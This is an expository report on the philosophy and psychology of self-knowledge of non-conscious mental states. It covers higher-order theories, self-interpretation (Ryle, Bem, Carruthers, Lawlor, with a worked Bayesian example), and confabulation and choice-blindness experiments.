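# Knowing One's Own Non-Conscious Mental States: Self-Interpretation, Transparency and Direct Access

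## What non-conscious mental states are and what knowing them involves

Self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own mental states, such as what one feels, thinks, believes or wants. Most philosophers since Descartes have held that it differs markedly from knowledge of the external world, including knowledge of other people's minds. The easy examples are knowing that one has a headache or is thinking about the weather. But people also have beliefs, desires and attitudes that they aren't thinking about at a given moment, and some that don't come to mind even when they try to identify them. In this report, a mental state is *non-conscious* when its subject is not currently conscious of being in it. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about how a person can come to know such a state, and about how good that knowledge can be.

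Suppose that Kate's therapist tells her that she distrusts her mother. The idea surprises her, because when she thinks about her mother she finds only affection, but she respects the therapist's judgment and comes to believe it. Over the next weeks she watches herself. She notices that she rings her aunt to check her mother's stories, and has done so for years. She notices how quickly she finds reasons not to leave her daughter with her mother for a weekend. After a while she no longer needs the therapist's word, because her own conduct has convinced her. (Kate comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003), though there the therapist is wrong, and Kate, who in fact trusts her mother, ends up with a false belief about herself.)

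Kate's case involves three things that people ordinarily don't distinguish: being in a mental state, knowing that one is in it, and the state's being conscious. Kate distrusted her mother long before the therapist spoke, which is why she was ringing her aunt. She now knows that she distrusts her mother, but the distrust may well not be conscious. When she thinks of her mother she still finds only affection, and she has concluded that she distrusts her much as she might reach a conclusion about a cousin's state of mind.

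In the original story, Kate sincerely judges that she distrusts her mother when she does not. Smithies, in *A Simple Theory of Introspection*, argues that people can also be in conscious states without believing that they are. One example is an infant who feels pain but lacks the concepts to believe that it does, and another is an athlete who does not notice a painful injury until the game is over. The athlete example is contested, since some philosophers would say that an unnoticed pain is not yet conscious.

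One could also deny that a distrust of which Kate was wholly unaware was a mental state. In English-speaking philosophy that was once the usual view. Von Eckhardt (1998), in *Introspection, psychology of*, says that the British Empiricists and William James followed Descartes in thinking that introspection reaches everything mental, while Leibniz, Kant and Schopenhauer thought that parts of the mind are hidden from it. The second view is now the usual one. Rosenthal (1986) defends it in *Two Concepts of Consciousness*. He argues that a state is mental because it is about something or has a sensory quality, and Kate's distrust is about her mother whether or not Kate is aware of it. People sometimes see what a friend is feeling before the friend does, and even if this is rare, it isn't puzzling. Rosenthal adds that if consciousness were what made a state mental, any explanation of consciousness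 in mental terms would be circular.

### Occurrent and dispositional states

An *occurrent* mental state is an event happening now, while a *dispositional* one is a standing condition that consists at least partly in tendencies to think, feel and act in certain ways. The difference resembles the one between "Corina is running a six-minute mile" and "Corina runs a six-minute mile", since only the second can be true while Corina is asleep. The entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this contrast to the mind with the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. The thought rarely crosses his mind, but when it does, he is in an occurrent state. The rest of the time his opinion is a dispositional state. He would wince if he saw a plaid tie in a shop window, and he would say it was hideous if anyone asked.

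Kate's distrust is dispositional too. It consists at least partly in her readiness to check, to hesitate, and to be unsurprised when one of her mother's stories turns out to be false. Knowing that she has this distrust therefore means knowing something about how she would react in many situations, most of which are not happening, and this seems harder than knowing that she has a headache.

An occurrent mental state can be unconscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, describe an anxiety that alters a person's mood and behaviour while staying unconscious. A Cartesian can say that between thoughts Harry has no actual mental state about ties, only a disposition to get into one. Rosenthal had already answered that non-conscious states often steer behaviour, and even the course of conscious thought, so they must be more than dispositions at least while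 they are doing this. This answer assumes that a bare disposition cannot steer behaviour or thought, which someone who takes dispositions to be causes need not accept.

A person's judgments can also conflict with her standing attitudes. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, imagines someone who sincerely reaffirms a proposition every time she considers it, while her automatic reactions, decisions and offhand remarks all go against it. Before therapy, Kate would have said "of course I trust her" and meant it. Schwitzgebel even suggests that there is no such thing as occurrent belief. On that view, judging is an event and believing is a standing condition, so no judgment is itself a belief. One can distinguish "judging" from "believing" in this way without deciding whether Schwitzgebel is right.

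### Kinds of non-conscious state

Harry's opinion of plaid is a *stored belief*, which comes to mind when someone asks him about it. On a common view, his memory contains a representation, and the question prompts him to retrieve it.

Other beliefs have never come up. Someone who knows that there are eight planets also believes, it seems natural to say, that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, fewer than four hundred, and so on without end. It is hard to credit that she has a separate representation in memory for each. The usual response is that she explicitly believes there are eight and implicitly believes whatever follows quickly from that. Quickness comes in degrees, though, so no sharp line divides what she believed all along from what she could easily have worked out. When she says "yes, I believe there are fewer than four hundred", she may be reporting a belief or forming one,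 and she may be unable to tell which. (Some philosophers reserve the word "dispositional" for these *unconsidered beliefs*. Harry's stored opinion is dispositional as well, so that usage invites confusion.)

Kate's distrust differs from both. When she asks herself whether she trusts her mother, she answers yes. Many philosophers accept unconscious beliefs and desires of roughly Freud's kind, which do not come to mind when the person looks for them. But a state can resist awareness even when the person has no motive for keeping it out. Two weeks after studying a list of word pairs, for example, people may remember almost none of them and yet learn the "forgotten" pairs faster the second time. Implicit attitudes, the evaluations that psychologists measure indirectly, for example by reaction times, may also be *resistant* states, though researchers dispute whether they are beliefs.

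Philosophers generally hold that early visual processing and the detection of speech sounds cannot be introspected at all (*Introspection*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010). But the disputes about self-knowledge mostly concern attitudes like Harry's and Kate's.

### The transitivity principle

Rosenthal's theory offers an explanation of how Kate can know about her distrust without its being conscious. It starts from the common-sense idea that if a man were wholly unaware of being in pain, we would not call his pain conscious. The general form of this idea is the *transitivity principle*, that a conscious state is one its subject is aware of being in. The name comes from grammar. "Conscious" is transitive when we say that a person is conscious *of* something, and intransitive when we say simply that a state is conscious. The principle explains intransitive consciousness in terms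 of transitive consciousness, since a state is conscious when its subject is conscious of being in it.

Weisberg and Rosenthal argue that this is not circular, because to be aware of something is to represent it, and representation can happen non-consciously, as it does in subliminal priming. On Rosenthal's version, the awareness is a thought about the state, called a *higher-order thought*. Giustina and Kriegel, in *Two Kinds of Introspection*, illustrate it with two people who want pistachio gelato, one consciously and one not. Only the first has a further thought to the effect that she wants gelato. This further thought is usually not conscious itself. If it had to be, it would need another thought about it, and so on indefinitely.

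Stated this simply, the principle counts too many states as conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal give the example of a jealous person who learns of the jealousy from someone trustworthy. The person is now aware of being jealous, but the jealousy may be no more conscious than before. They therefore add the condition that the awareness must seem direct to the subject, meaning that she is not aware of any inference or observation that led her to it.

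Kate fails this condition. She reasons roughly that she checks her mother's stories and keeps her daughter away from her, that people who trust someone do not act like that, and that she therefore distrusts her mother. The conclusion is true, and it is a thought about her own state. But she could recite the grounds for it, and her awareness of the distrust plainly seems to her to come through them. Her *judgment that* she distrusts her mother has become conscious, but the distrust itself has not. The distrust could still become conscious later. One evening her mother may begin a story and Kate may find herself aware, without any reasoning she can detect, that she does not believe a word of it and has felt this way for a long time.

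The theory requires only that the awareness seem immediate to the subject. In 1986 Rosenthal required that it not rely on inference, as people ordinarily conceive of inference. Giustina and Kriegel, explaining the theory, reserve the word "inference" for things a person does consciously, and they allow that unconscious processes resembling inference may underlie the awareness. So if fast, unnoticed interpretation gave Kate an awareness of distrust that struck her as immediate, her distrust would count as conscious, even though she had in fact worked it out. On this theory the feeling of immediacy is part of what makes a state conscious, but it is poor evidence about how the subject came to know of the state.

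Some higher-order theorists relax the principle and require only that the subject be *disposed* to become aware of the state. That would make stored beliefs like Harry's conscious nearly all the time. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that a person is disposed to notice the feeling in her left foot as soon as someone mentions it, but it does not follow that the feeling was already conscious. They think being disposed to be aware of something is different from being aware of it, just as being disposed to see something is different from seeing it.

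*Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness are Empirically False* rejects the principle outright. It draws on studies of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental processes, to argue that a subject can be aware of a mental state without that state's becoming conscious. This would count against higher-order theories but not against the description of Kate, who is aware of a state that is not conscious. One can reject Rosenthal's account of consciousness and still distinguish knowing about a state from the state's being conscious.

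### Two claims inside "privileged access"

Philosophers often say that people have privileged access to their own minds. They may mean that a person's beliefs about her own states are more *secure* (more likely to amount to knowledge) than an observer's, or that she has a *method* of finding out about those states that nobody else can use on her. Byrne, in *Introspection and Evidence*, calls the greater security "privileged" and the exclusively first-person method "peculiar", but many writers use one phrase for both.

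Claims about security come in several strengths. A person is infallible about her states if she cannot be mistaken in thinking she is in one, and omniscient about them if being in one is enough for knowing it. The misinformed Kate of the original story is a counterexample to both, since she wrongly thinks she distrusts her mother and fails to see that she trusts her. Few philosophers now defend either claim for all mental states. The comparative claim is much weaker, as Byrne illustrates with a novice astronomer who takes the pole star for Venus and so is quite bad at knowing whether he is seeing a planet. He is probably worse at knowing whether his colleague sees one, because her eyes may be shut or her telescope pointed somewhere else.

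A person can have a way of knowing her own mental states that no one else can use, yet be no more reliable about them than other people are. Donald Davidson seems to have thought otherwise. He reasoned that people usually know what they believe without using evidence, so their statements about their beliefs avoid the failings of conclusions drawn from evidence and therefore carry a special authority. Byrne thinks this is a mistake and offers a good counterexample, a clairvoyant into whose head the winners of horse races simply pop. Her predictions rest on no evidence, and sometimes they are knowledge, but most of them could still be wrong. Similarly, a person could have hunches about her own motives that no one else could have about them, and be wrong more often than her friends are.

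Self-knowledge can also be more secure than knowledge of others without relying on a special method. Gilbert Ryle, writing in 1949, held that in principle John Doe finds out about himself in the same ways as he finds out about Richard Roe. Doe might still know himself better because he is always present to observe what he does. But Ryle thought some things are easier to find out about other people, and more data does not always lead to a better conclusion. Kate's therapist, for example, reached the right conclusion before Kate did, even though Kate had decades of data about herself.

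Byrne makes a parallel point in a review of Peter Carruthers's book *The Opacity of Mind* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He distinguishes security from access without *interpretation*, meaning access that uses no background information about one's circumstances, behaviour or other mental states. These are also independent, except that a person who relies on background information cannot be infallible, because such information is sometimes wrong.

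If experiments find that people often make mistakes about their own attitudes, that is evidence against the claim that self-knowledge is secure, but it does not by itself show that people learn about their own attitudes in the same way they learn about other people's.

### What counts as introspection

Philosophers disagree about whether introspection is direct, although the word, which means "looking within", suggests that it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection, the process must at least aim at judgments about one's own mental states, and only those that are current or just past. Many writers add further conditions, each of which others reject: that the process must be relatively direct, that it must detect a state that was already there, or that it must take some special effort of reflection.

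Rosenthal's own usage is narrower still. He defines introspection as deliberate attention to states that are already in the stream of consciousness, so nobody could introspect a non-conscious state. Smithies uses the word for whatever distinctive way people have of knowing their own minds. Byrne's usage is broader and covers any *unaided* means by which a person knows her present mental states. Observing oneself as Ryle described counts, but being told that one is angry or reading it off a brain scanner does not.

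Byrne's usage is the best one here, because requiring directness would settle by definition a question that should be argued. In this report, *introspection* therefore means any unaided way of finding out about one's present mental states, direct or not. One drawback is that Kate then counts as introspecting when she infers her mental state from her phone calls to her aunt. Many philosophers would deny this, since anyone who knew about the calls could make the same inference. Another drawback is that the common claim that Freudian states are closed to introspection has to be restated as the claim that they are closed to *direct* access. What the therapist told Kate is testimony on any of these definitions.

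That leaves three ways Kate might learn, without help, of a state she is not conscious of. She could use *self-interpretation*, working out the state from cues such as her behaviour, feelings, mental images and inner speech, using what she understands about how minds work. Carruthers thinks people learn of all their beliefs and decisions this way. She could use the *transparency procedure*, which philosophers usually trace to a remark of Gareth Evans, and settle whether she believes something by considering whether it is true. Or she could have *direct access* to the state, knowing it without inferring it from cues or from a judgment about the world.

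## How self-interpretation works

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle claimed that people find out about themselves much as they find out about others. A man might learn that he is vain, for instance, by noticing how he behaves when people praise someone else. Ryle was attacking the idea that mental processes reveal themselves to whoever has them, so that a woman who is wondering about a puzzle knows, just by wondering, that she is doing so. He compared mental processes, on that view, to phosphorescent tropical sea-water, which glows by its own light.

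Ryle accepted that people have private mental events, such as silent speech, daydreams and mental images, although some readers took him to deny it. As Schwitzgebel explains in a blog post, *Gilbert Ryle's Secret Grotto* (2007), Ryle was mocking the idea of a "secret grotto" of inner actions that come before the outward ones. He thought a person learns from her silent monologue much what a bystander would learn from the same words spoken aloud. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him calling this "eavesdropping" and saying that "there is nothing intrinsically proprietary about this activity", although nobody else can overhear the silent part. The comparison also implies that people often know each other's minds easily, as the MIT seminar notes *The Rylean Theory Theory, or Inferentialism* (2015) point out. For example, when a colleague says "I'm starving", people can tell that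 he wants lunch without laborious reasoning.

In the late 1960s the social psychologist Daryl Bem turned a similar idea into an empirical theory. His stock example was a man who, asked whether he likes brown bread, says he supposes he does, since he is always eating it. The man's wife could give the same answer for the same reason. According to Bem's *self-perception theory*, people infer their attitudes from their behaviour and its circumstances, but only to the extent that their internal cues are weak, ambiguous or hard to interpret.

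That condition separates Bem from his main rivals. People who freely agree to argue for a position they oppose often report afterwards that they oppose it less. According to Leon Festinger's *dissonance theory*, the conflict causes discomfort, which people relieve by changing their attitude. Bem thought they simply look at what they did and conclude that they can't be so opposed to the position. Greenwald (1975) set out what each theory predicts if people are first reminded of their original view. Dissonance theory predicts a larger change, because the reminder makes the conflict more vivid. Bem's theory predicts a smaller one, because the reminder gives people a clear internal cue and so less need to consult their behaviour.

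Bem's condition may also explain why Kate took so long to discover her distrust. When she thinks about her mother, she finds affection, a strong and clear cue, so she had no reason to examine her phone calls until the therapist gave her one.

In *How we know our minds* (1993), the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argued that knowing our own minds and knowing other people's both depend on a theory of how minds work, which children have to acquire. In her view, adults are wrong to think they know their own minds from experience and other people's by inference. Her evidence was that many three-year-olds consistently misreport mental states they were in moments earlier.

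In one task of this kind, an experimenter shows a child a crayon box and asks what is inside. The child says crayons. The experimenter opens the box to show that it holds birthday candles, closes it, and asks what the child thought was in it before it was opened. Young children often answer "candles". They also tend to say that a friend who has never seen the box will expect candles. Children get better at both questions at about four, when, on Gopnik's account, they come to understand that beliefs represent the world and can represent it wrongly. Adults feel that they perceive their own minds directly, but Gopnik suggests that this feeling comes from expertise, much as a good chess player, after years of practice, seems just to see that her queen is in danger.

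The task concerns a past belief, so it is only indirect evidence about how people know their present ones. In a commentary published with Gopnik's reply, one critic suggested that three-year-olds may be directly aware of what they think without yet understanding that it is something they *think*. Others blamed limits on how children process information. Gopnik replied that each critic had proposed a different explanation, so if there was a better one than hers, it was not obvious.

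Her argument is most persuasive if children find the two questions equally hard, and a 2001 meta-analysis of more than fifty studies found no significant difference between them. Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, pooled 91 papers and datasets, and separately analysed data from 1,231 children tested by a single laboratory. In both analyses, young three-year-olds did better on the question about their own earlier belief, while older four-year-olds did better on the question about someone else's. The effect is small and reached statistical significance in fewer than half of simulated experiments with 200 children in each age group, which may be why earlier researchers missed it.

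Sobel considers one interpretation on which young children have some privileged access to their own knowledge. For older children, the question about themselves may become a test of memory, which hindsight distorts. This interpretation would count against Gopnik. But a child who has just said "crayons" aloud may also remember saying it, and she has no such memory to help her predict what her absent friend will think. Self-interpretation with better data could therefore produce the same early advantage.

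### Deciding while sitting still

Suppose Kate is on a train with her eyes closed, wondering who should look after her daughter on Saturday, and decides to ask her aunt. If the passenger beside her asked what she had decided, she could say at once, without waiting to see whom she telephones. She has not moved or spoken, so she cannot have learned of her decision from her outward behaviour. Any theory on which people learn of their attitudes only from what they visibly do is therefore false.

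Ryle can reply that Kate overheard her silent monologue, perhaps the words "I'll ask my aunt." But those words could express a decision or a prediction, or Kate could be rehearsing how they would sound to her mother. Overhearing them isn't enough to tell her which. Carruthers, in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, has a theory of how people interpret such words as expressing a decision.

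Carruthers calls it the *interpretive sensory-access theory*. It relies on *global broadcasting*, the idea that when a person attends to a sight or a sound, the brain makes the result available to many of its systems at once, such as those for memory and planning. One of these is a mindreading faculty, which Carruthers thinks evolved for understanding other people and which humans later came to use on themselves. Its inputs are what a person sees, hears and feels in her body, and her inner speech and mental images. According to Byrne's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Carruthers also includes current feelings of wanting or liking. But the faculty has no direct access to judgments, decisions, intentions or stored beliefs, so it must infer them from their sensory effects and from behaviour.

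On the train, the input is the sentence in Kate's head, perhaps with a picture of her aunt's kitchen and a slight feeling of relief. The faculty combines this with the background information that Kate has been weighing up who to ask, that Saturday is two days away, and that the sentence came just as she stopped weighing it up. Its output is the thought *I have decided to ask my aunt*, which she can tell the other passenger.

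The process is *interpretive* in Carruthers's sense because it uses information about Kate's circumstances, behaviour and other mental states. Without that information, the faculty could not distinguish a decision from a rehearsal.

Carruthers concludes that people have hardly any kinds of conscious attitude. On his view, Kate is conscious of a sentence and of some relief, but her decision is no more conscious than her distrust of her mother. She knows about both by interpretation, though she recognized the decision within a second and the distrust only after weeks. On Rosenthal's theory, the decision would be conscious because her awareness of it seems immediate to her.

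On Carruthers's theory, Kate could not know about a decision that left no trace in words, images, feelings or conduct, because she would have nothing to interpret. Reliable reports of such decisions would refute the theory.

### Why it seems direct

People almost never catch themselves interpreting their own thoughts. Carruthers explains this by proposing that the mindreading faculty contains two rules:

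1. If someone thinks that she is in a mental state, then she is in it.
2. If someone thinks that she is not in a mental state, then she is not in it.

These rules are shortcuts for understanding other people. When a friend says she is angry, assuming that she is right about herself usually saves effort. Carruthers argues that an efficient mindreading system would probably have such rules, but he does not claim to have observed them at work.

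He thinks the two rules affect how people understand speech. When Kate listens to her mother, her mindreading faculty quickly forms a first interpretation from the words, the tone and the context. It also allows for the possibility that her mother is lying or hiding her motives. If the first interpretation has weak support, or a mistake would have serious consequences, the faculty signals Kate to slow down and consider alternatives, and she becomes aware that she is interpreting. When the speech is her own, the two rules exclude any difference between what she thinks her attitude is and what it is. The faculty therefore keeps the first interpretation without signalling her, and it seems to her that she simply knows her attitude.

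Byrne objects that this explains the wrong intuition. The rules might explain why people are tempted to think they cannot be mistaken about their own minds. But Carruthers needs to explain why people think they know their minds without using background information, and Byrne doubts that ordinary people have any view about that. Byrne seems right about the two rules taken alone. The missing signal is a better explanation, because it explains why Kate doesn't notice any interpretation, whether or not she has an opinion about how she gets her knowledge.

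### Sensations and theoretical concepts

Carruthers makes an exception for sensory states. The mindreading faculty receives visual information directly, so it can produce the thought *I am seeing a red tomato* without using facts about what the person has been doing or thinking. But it needs the concept of seeing, and some philosophers hold that all such concepts belong to a theory.

The idea goes back to Wilfrid Sellars, who in 1956 imagined a community whose members could talk only about public objects and behaviour. One of them, Jones, explains his neighbours' intelligent behaviour by supposing that inner episodes resembling speech produce it. He also supposes that they have sense impressions, which help explain why someone can seem to see a red object when there isn't one. Then he teaches his neighbours to report these states in themselves. On this Sellarsian view, even a person who reports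 a sensation of red is applying a theory.

Some philosophers argue that if mental states are theoretical entities, people must infer their own states from observed data, presumably behaviour, just as they infer other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Stephen Stich as an example. Sellars disagreed. A trained physicist can look at a trail in a cloud chamber and report a particle without inferring it, and Jones's neighbours learn to report their impressions in the same way. Having a theoretical concept may require a theory, but a person can apply the concept without making an inference at the time.

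Carruthers's definition allows for this, because it counts a process as interpretive only if it uses information about the particular subject, not just general knowledge about what seeing is. So he could accept that reports of sensations depend on a theory and still say that people make them without interpretation. These reports could also be mistaken, because having a sensation does not guarantee that one classifies it correctly. A blindfolded man who expects a hot iron, for example, might briefly classify the touch of an ice cube as burning.

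Byrne raises a problem with the exception. Someone who holds a ripe tomato behind her back can know that there is a red tomato there, but she does not see it. So having information about a tomato is not enough for someone to know that she is seeing one. Carruthers has more to say about this, since visual information differs from tactile information, but Byrne thinks he underplays the difficulty. Byrne also sees no reason why these judgments should come from the faculty people use to understand others.

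### Four models

In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) compared four models of how mindreading relates to self-knowledge, including his own. Only his denies that people can introspect (in his sense, directly access) attitudes such as beliefs and decisions. The models also differ over which ability a person could lose while keeping the other.

| Model | How people know their own attitudes | How they know other people's | What injury or illness could do |
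|---|---|---|---|
| Two mechanisms | A monitoring mechanism detects them | A separate mindreading mechanism infers them | Destroy either ability and spare the other |
| One mechanism, two modes of access | The mindreading faculty receives information about them through an inner channel | The same faculty interprets behaviour | Destroy both, or cut the inner channel and spare knowledge of others |
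| Self-knowledge first | Introspection detects them | People imagine being in the other person's place, introspect the result and attribute it to that person | Destroy knowledge of others and spare self-knowledge, but not the reverse |
| Mindreading first (Carruthers) | The mindreading faculty interprets behaviour and sensory cues | The same faculty interprets behaviour | Destroy both, but not the faculty's work on one side only |

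In *Reading One's Own Mind*, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich defend a model with two mechanisms, either of which can be damaged while the other still works. They suggest that some cases of schizophrenia and autism may be examples of such damage. Carruthers thinks the evidence from both conditions favours his own theory.

Such cases are harder to use than they look in the table. A patient who lost her inner speech would lose much of her evidence about herself, so Carruthers would also expect her self-knowledge to suffer more than her knowledge of others. Someone who believes in an inner channel could say that the same patient had lost that channel. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know whether she could still report attitudes that left no sensory trace.

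Evidence from children bears mainly on the third model. If people understand others by first introspecting their own states, self-knowledge should develop before knowledge of others. The younger children in Sobel's data fit this prediction. The older ones did better with other people's beliefs than with their own, which doesn't fit without a further explanation, such as the one about memory.

Carruthers relies most on evidence that people make mistakes about their own attitudes. If people always interpret themselves, misleading cues should make them misjudge their own attitudes in the same ways they misjudge other people's, and he thinks experiments on confabulation show this. His opponents can say that people sometimes interpret themselves and sometimes have direct access. Carruthers replies that they must then explain when people do each, and that no explanation so far fits all the data.

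### "Have another"

The interpretation Carruthers describes is too fast to notice. Lawlor (2009), in *Knowing What One Wants*, describes a slower kind that takes effort. In her example, Katherine is watching her son sleep in his crib when she is startled to hear the words "have another" in her head. She realises she has been thinking about a second child on and off, but she can't tell whether the words are an instruction, a question, or the answer to something she has been half-deliberating about.

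After that, Katherine starts to notice things. While putting away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of how a newborn feels in her arms. When an acquaintance says that she is pregnant, Katherine feels something that could be envy. She tries saying to herself "I think I want another", to see whether it sticks, and it may not. So she begins deliberately picturing a newborn and the night feedings. She notices that she enjoys lingering over them, and later recalls how the imagining felt. If she discovers that every baby she imagines is just like the son she already has, she may conclude that she wants "to have him all over again".

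Lawlor calls this *causal self-interpretation*, because Katherine is looking for the cause of what goes through her mind. She asks why she keeps thinking about babies rather than what would make it reasonable to think about them, and her answer need not show that having another child is a good idea. Her answer also has to fit with how she interprets her other thoughts and feelings. If she decides that what she felt about her acquaintance was not envy, her conclusion that she wants another child has less support.

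Katherine can't be certain that she has got it right. Lawlor describes two signs that she may have. The desire she ascribes to herself explains why she has been imagining babies so often, and once she has ascribed it, her imaginings change. She begins to feel anticipation, and asks "how might we?" instead of "do I want this?" A feeling of relief is a weaker sign, since some people dislike uncertainty so much that they accept the first answer they find. Provisionally assuming that one has a desire can also create evidence for it. If Katherine keeps the old baby clothes because she thinks she may want another child, she can't later treat having kept them as independent evidence that she does.

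Lawlor offers a speculative explanation of how a desire could produce such convenient clues. A person has many needs and attitudes but limited attention, so a desire is more likely to affect what she does if it causes vivid images that hold her attention. Although nobody sent these images, they can seem like messages from a hidden part of herself.

Lawlor restricts her account to what she calls conscious desires, which are on a person's mind or face no systematic barrier to becoming so. Katherine's desire, if she has one, may still be non-conscious in this report's sense, since she is not yet aware of having it. Lawlor thinks it is probably uncontroversial that desires that do face such a barrier can be known only by inference. Kate's distrust may be a state of this kind, though it leaves traces in her conduct, and self-interpretation could not reveal a state that left none.

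The difference between Lawlor and Carruthers also affects what makes a self-ascription knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Carruthers, the mindreading faculty's output is knowledge roughly because the faculty is reliable, whether or not the person could say what it relied on. Lawlor's account suits philosophers who want the person herself to have access to the grounds. Katherine can review the words, feelings and images, and reconsider them if someone challenges her.

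This makes Lawlor's account more vulnerable to an objection that one commentator raised against Carruthers's essay. Suppose a student silently tells herself that university fees should not go up. This gives her a reason to attribute that belief to herself only if she has grounds for thinking that her inner speech usually matches her beliefs. To get those grounds, it seems, she would have had to compare the two in the past, which requires some other way of knowing her beliefs. Carruthers can say that the process only has to be reliable, but Lawlor would need a different answer. She might say that the student learned from other people how words relate to later choices, and then found that her own choices usually agreed with what she had told herself. That answer is reasonable, though few people could give it if asked.

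### Combining the cues

Some invented numbers make Katherine's inference easier to follow. Suppose that she starts at even odds, with a 50 percent chance that she wants another child. She pictures a newborn and has a warm feeling, which is 0.8 likely if she has the desire and 0.3 likely if she does not. The thought "have another" also keeps coming back, which is 0.5 likely if she has the desire and 0.25 likely if she does not. The warm feeling multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, and the recurring thought multiplies them by 0.5/0.25, or 2:

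$$1 \times \frac{0.8}{0.3} \times \frac{0.5}{0.25} \approx 5.33$$

Odds of 5.33 to 1 are a probability of about 84 percent. With the feeling alone, it would have been 73 percent. Neither cue is very strong evidence by itself, since both are fairly common in people who don't want another child.

The calculation assumes that the cues are independent, meaning that if we knew whether Katherine had the desire, learning about one cue wouldn't help us predict the other. This may be false, because the words "have another" might make her picture a newborn, and the picture might cause the feeling. If the recurring thought added no evidence beyond the feeling, she should stay at 73 percent. The result also depends on the starting probability. If she had begun at 20 percent, the same two cues would have brought her only to 57 percent.

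Suppose that she has told her husband about the thought but not about the feeling. If he also begins at even odds, he gets to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. He may then add evidence of his own, such as noticing that she has kept the baby clothes, though she has not thought about why. If this has a probability of 0.6 if she wants another child and 0.4 if she does not, his odds rise to 3 to 1, or 75 percent, still below her 84 percent. Both reason from cues in the same way, and she is ahead only because she has a cue that he lacks.

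The same cue can mislead her. Suppose she has the warm feeling while standing over the crib, and it comes from tenderness towards the boy asleep in it. In that setting, the feeling has a probability of 0.8 whether or not she wants another child, so it should not change the odds. Given the recurring thought, the right probability that she wants another child is 67 percent. Leaving the clothes aside, her husband reaches that figure because he doesn't know about the feeling, while Katherine still arrives at 84 percent because she takes the feeling as a sign of desire.

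She could find the mistake by picturing a different baby while she is away from the crib, perhaps a girl with another temperament and another face. If she feels the warmth again, that is better evidence that she wants a second child. If she feels it only when she pictures her son, she may want to have him all over again.

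## Evidence that people interpret themselves without noticing

When Katherine mistakes tenderness towards her son for a desire to have another child, she can't tell from the experience that she is wrong. Psychologists have tried to produce mistakes like this on purpose. They influence what a person does in a way that is hard to notice, then ask her why she did it. If she gives a fluent explanation that can't be right, she probably didn't get it by looking inward and finding the true cause.

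### Stockings, shocks and detergent

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many such experiments in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their own, they set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked shoppers which was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They explained their choices by the knit, the sheerness or the workmanship. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference.

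Kozuch and Nichols (2011), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, describe another experiment that Nisbett and Wilson relied on. Volunteers swallowed a dummy pill and then took electric shocks of increasing strength. The experimenters told some of them that the pill would cause palpitations, irregular breathing and butterflies in the stomach, which are typical effects of a shock. They told the others to expect numb feet, itching and a slight headache. The first group accepted about four times as much shock on average, presumably because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. But only three of the 12 people in that group reported having thought this. A typical participant suggested instead that he might have got used to shocks from building radios as a teenager.

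In a third experiment, people who had memorised a list of word pairs that included "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as the reason for their answer.

In all three experiments, people seem not to have known what caused their responses, though they were not wrong about the responses themselves. A shopper who said she preferred the fourth pair of stockings presumably did prefer it, just as Kate could be right that she distrusts her mother but wrong about why. Nisbett and Wilson accepted this distinction and allowed that a person may well know what she is attending to or intends.

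Even the claim about causes holds only if the experimenters identified the right causes. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and put off choosing in case a later pair was better. If the last pair then felt finest to a shopper, "the knit is finer" correctly explained her choice, although she didn't know why it felt that way. Similarly, the volunteers who denied thinking about the pill may have been right, if it affected them without their thinking about it.

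Better evidence that people were interpreting themselves comes from Nisbett and Wilson, who found that outsiders told about an experiment often explained the participants' behavior the same way the participants did. If the participants had consulted their own minds, their explanations should have been more accurate than the outsiders'. It seems more likely that both groups relied on the same common-sense ideas about why people do things.

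In *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), Wilson conceded that the 1977 paper had gone too far. He still thought that people must infer the causes of a response when unconscious processes produce it, but he accepted that they have privileged access to its causes when conscious thought produces it. For example, a diner who works out 15 percent of the bill in her head knows why she left that tip. Carruthers could agree, but would add that she knows this by interpreting the sums she silently recited.

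### Switched photographs

Choice blindness experiments seem to show people making a more serious mistake. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked participants to explain their choice. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. According to *This is the person you selected* (2014), participants missed 308 of the 354 switches, or 87 percent, and many explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. UCF Pressbooks' *Thinking and Intelligence* adds that participants first defended the wrong face but later mentioned the switch in about another 10 percent of cases.

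Other researchers have found the effect many times, using computer displays, voices, textures, jam and tea. Here people seem to be wrong about an attitude, not only about its cause, because they say they preferred one face when they preferred the other. However, they are asked about a choice they made some seconds earlier, so they may have misremembered it, or changed their minds after looking at the new face. If they now prefer the new face, they are wrong only about their earlier preference.

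They may also have noticed the switch and said nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (December 2025) with 41 participants who chose between colour photographs on a computer. The experimenters switched eight of each participant's choices and measured the participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Participants reported 56 percent of the switches at the time and correctly identified 84 percent afterwards, once told about the switches. Their pupils also widened at switches they had not reported. Ten people never mentioned a switch during the task, and nine of them later said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten admitted giving reasons for pictures they had not chosen. Anyone who did so knowingly was playing along rather than confabulating.

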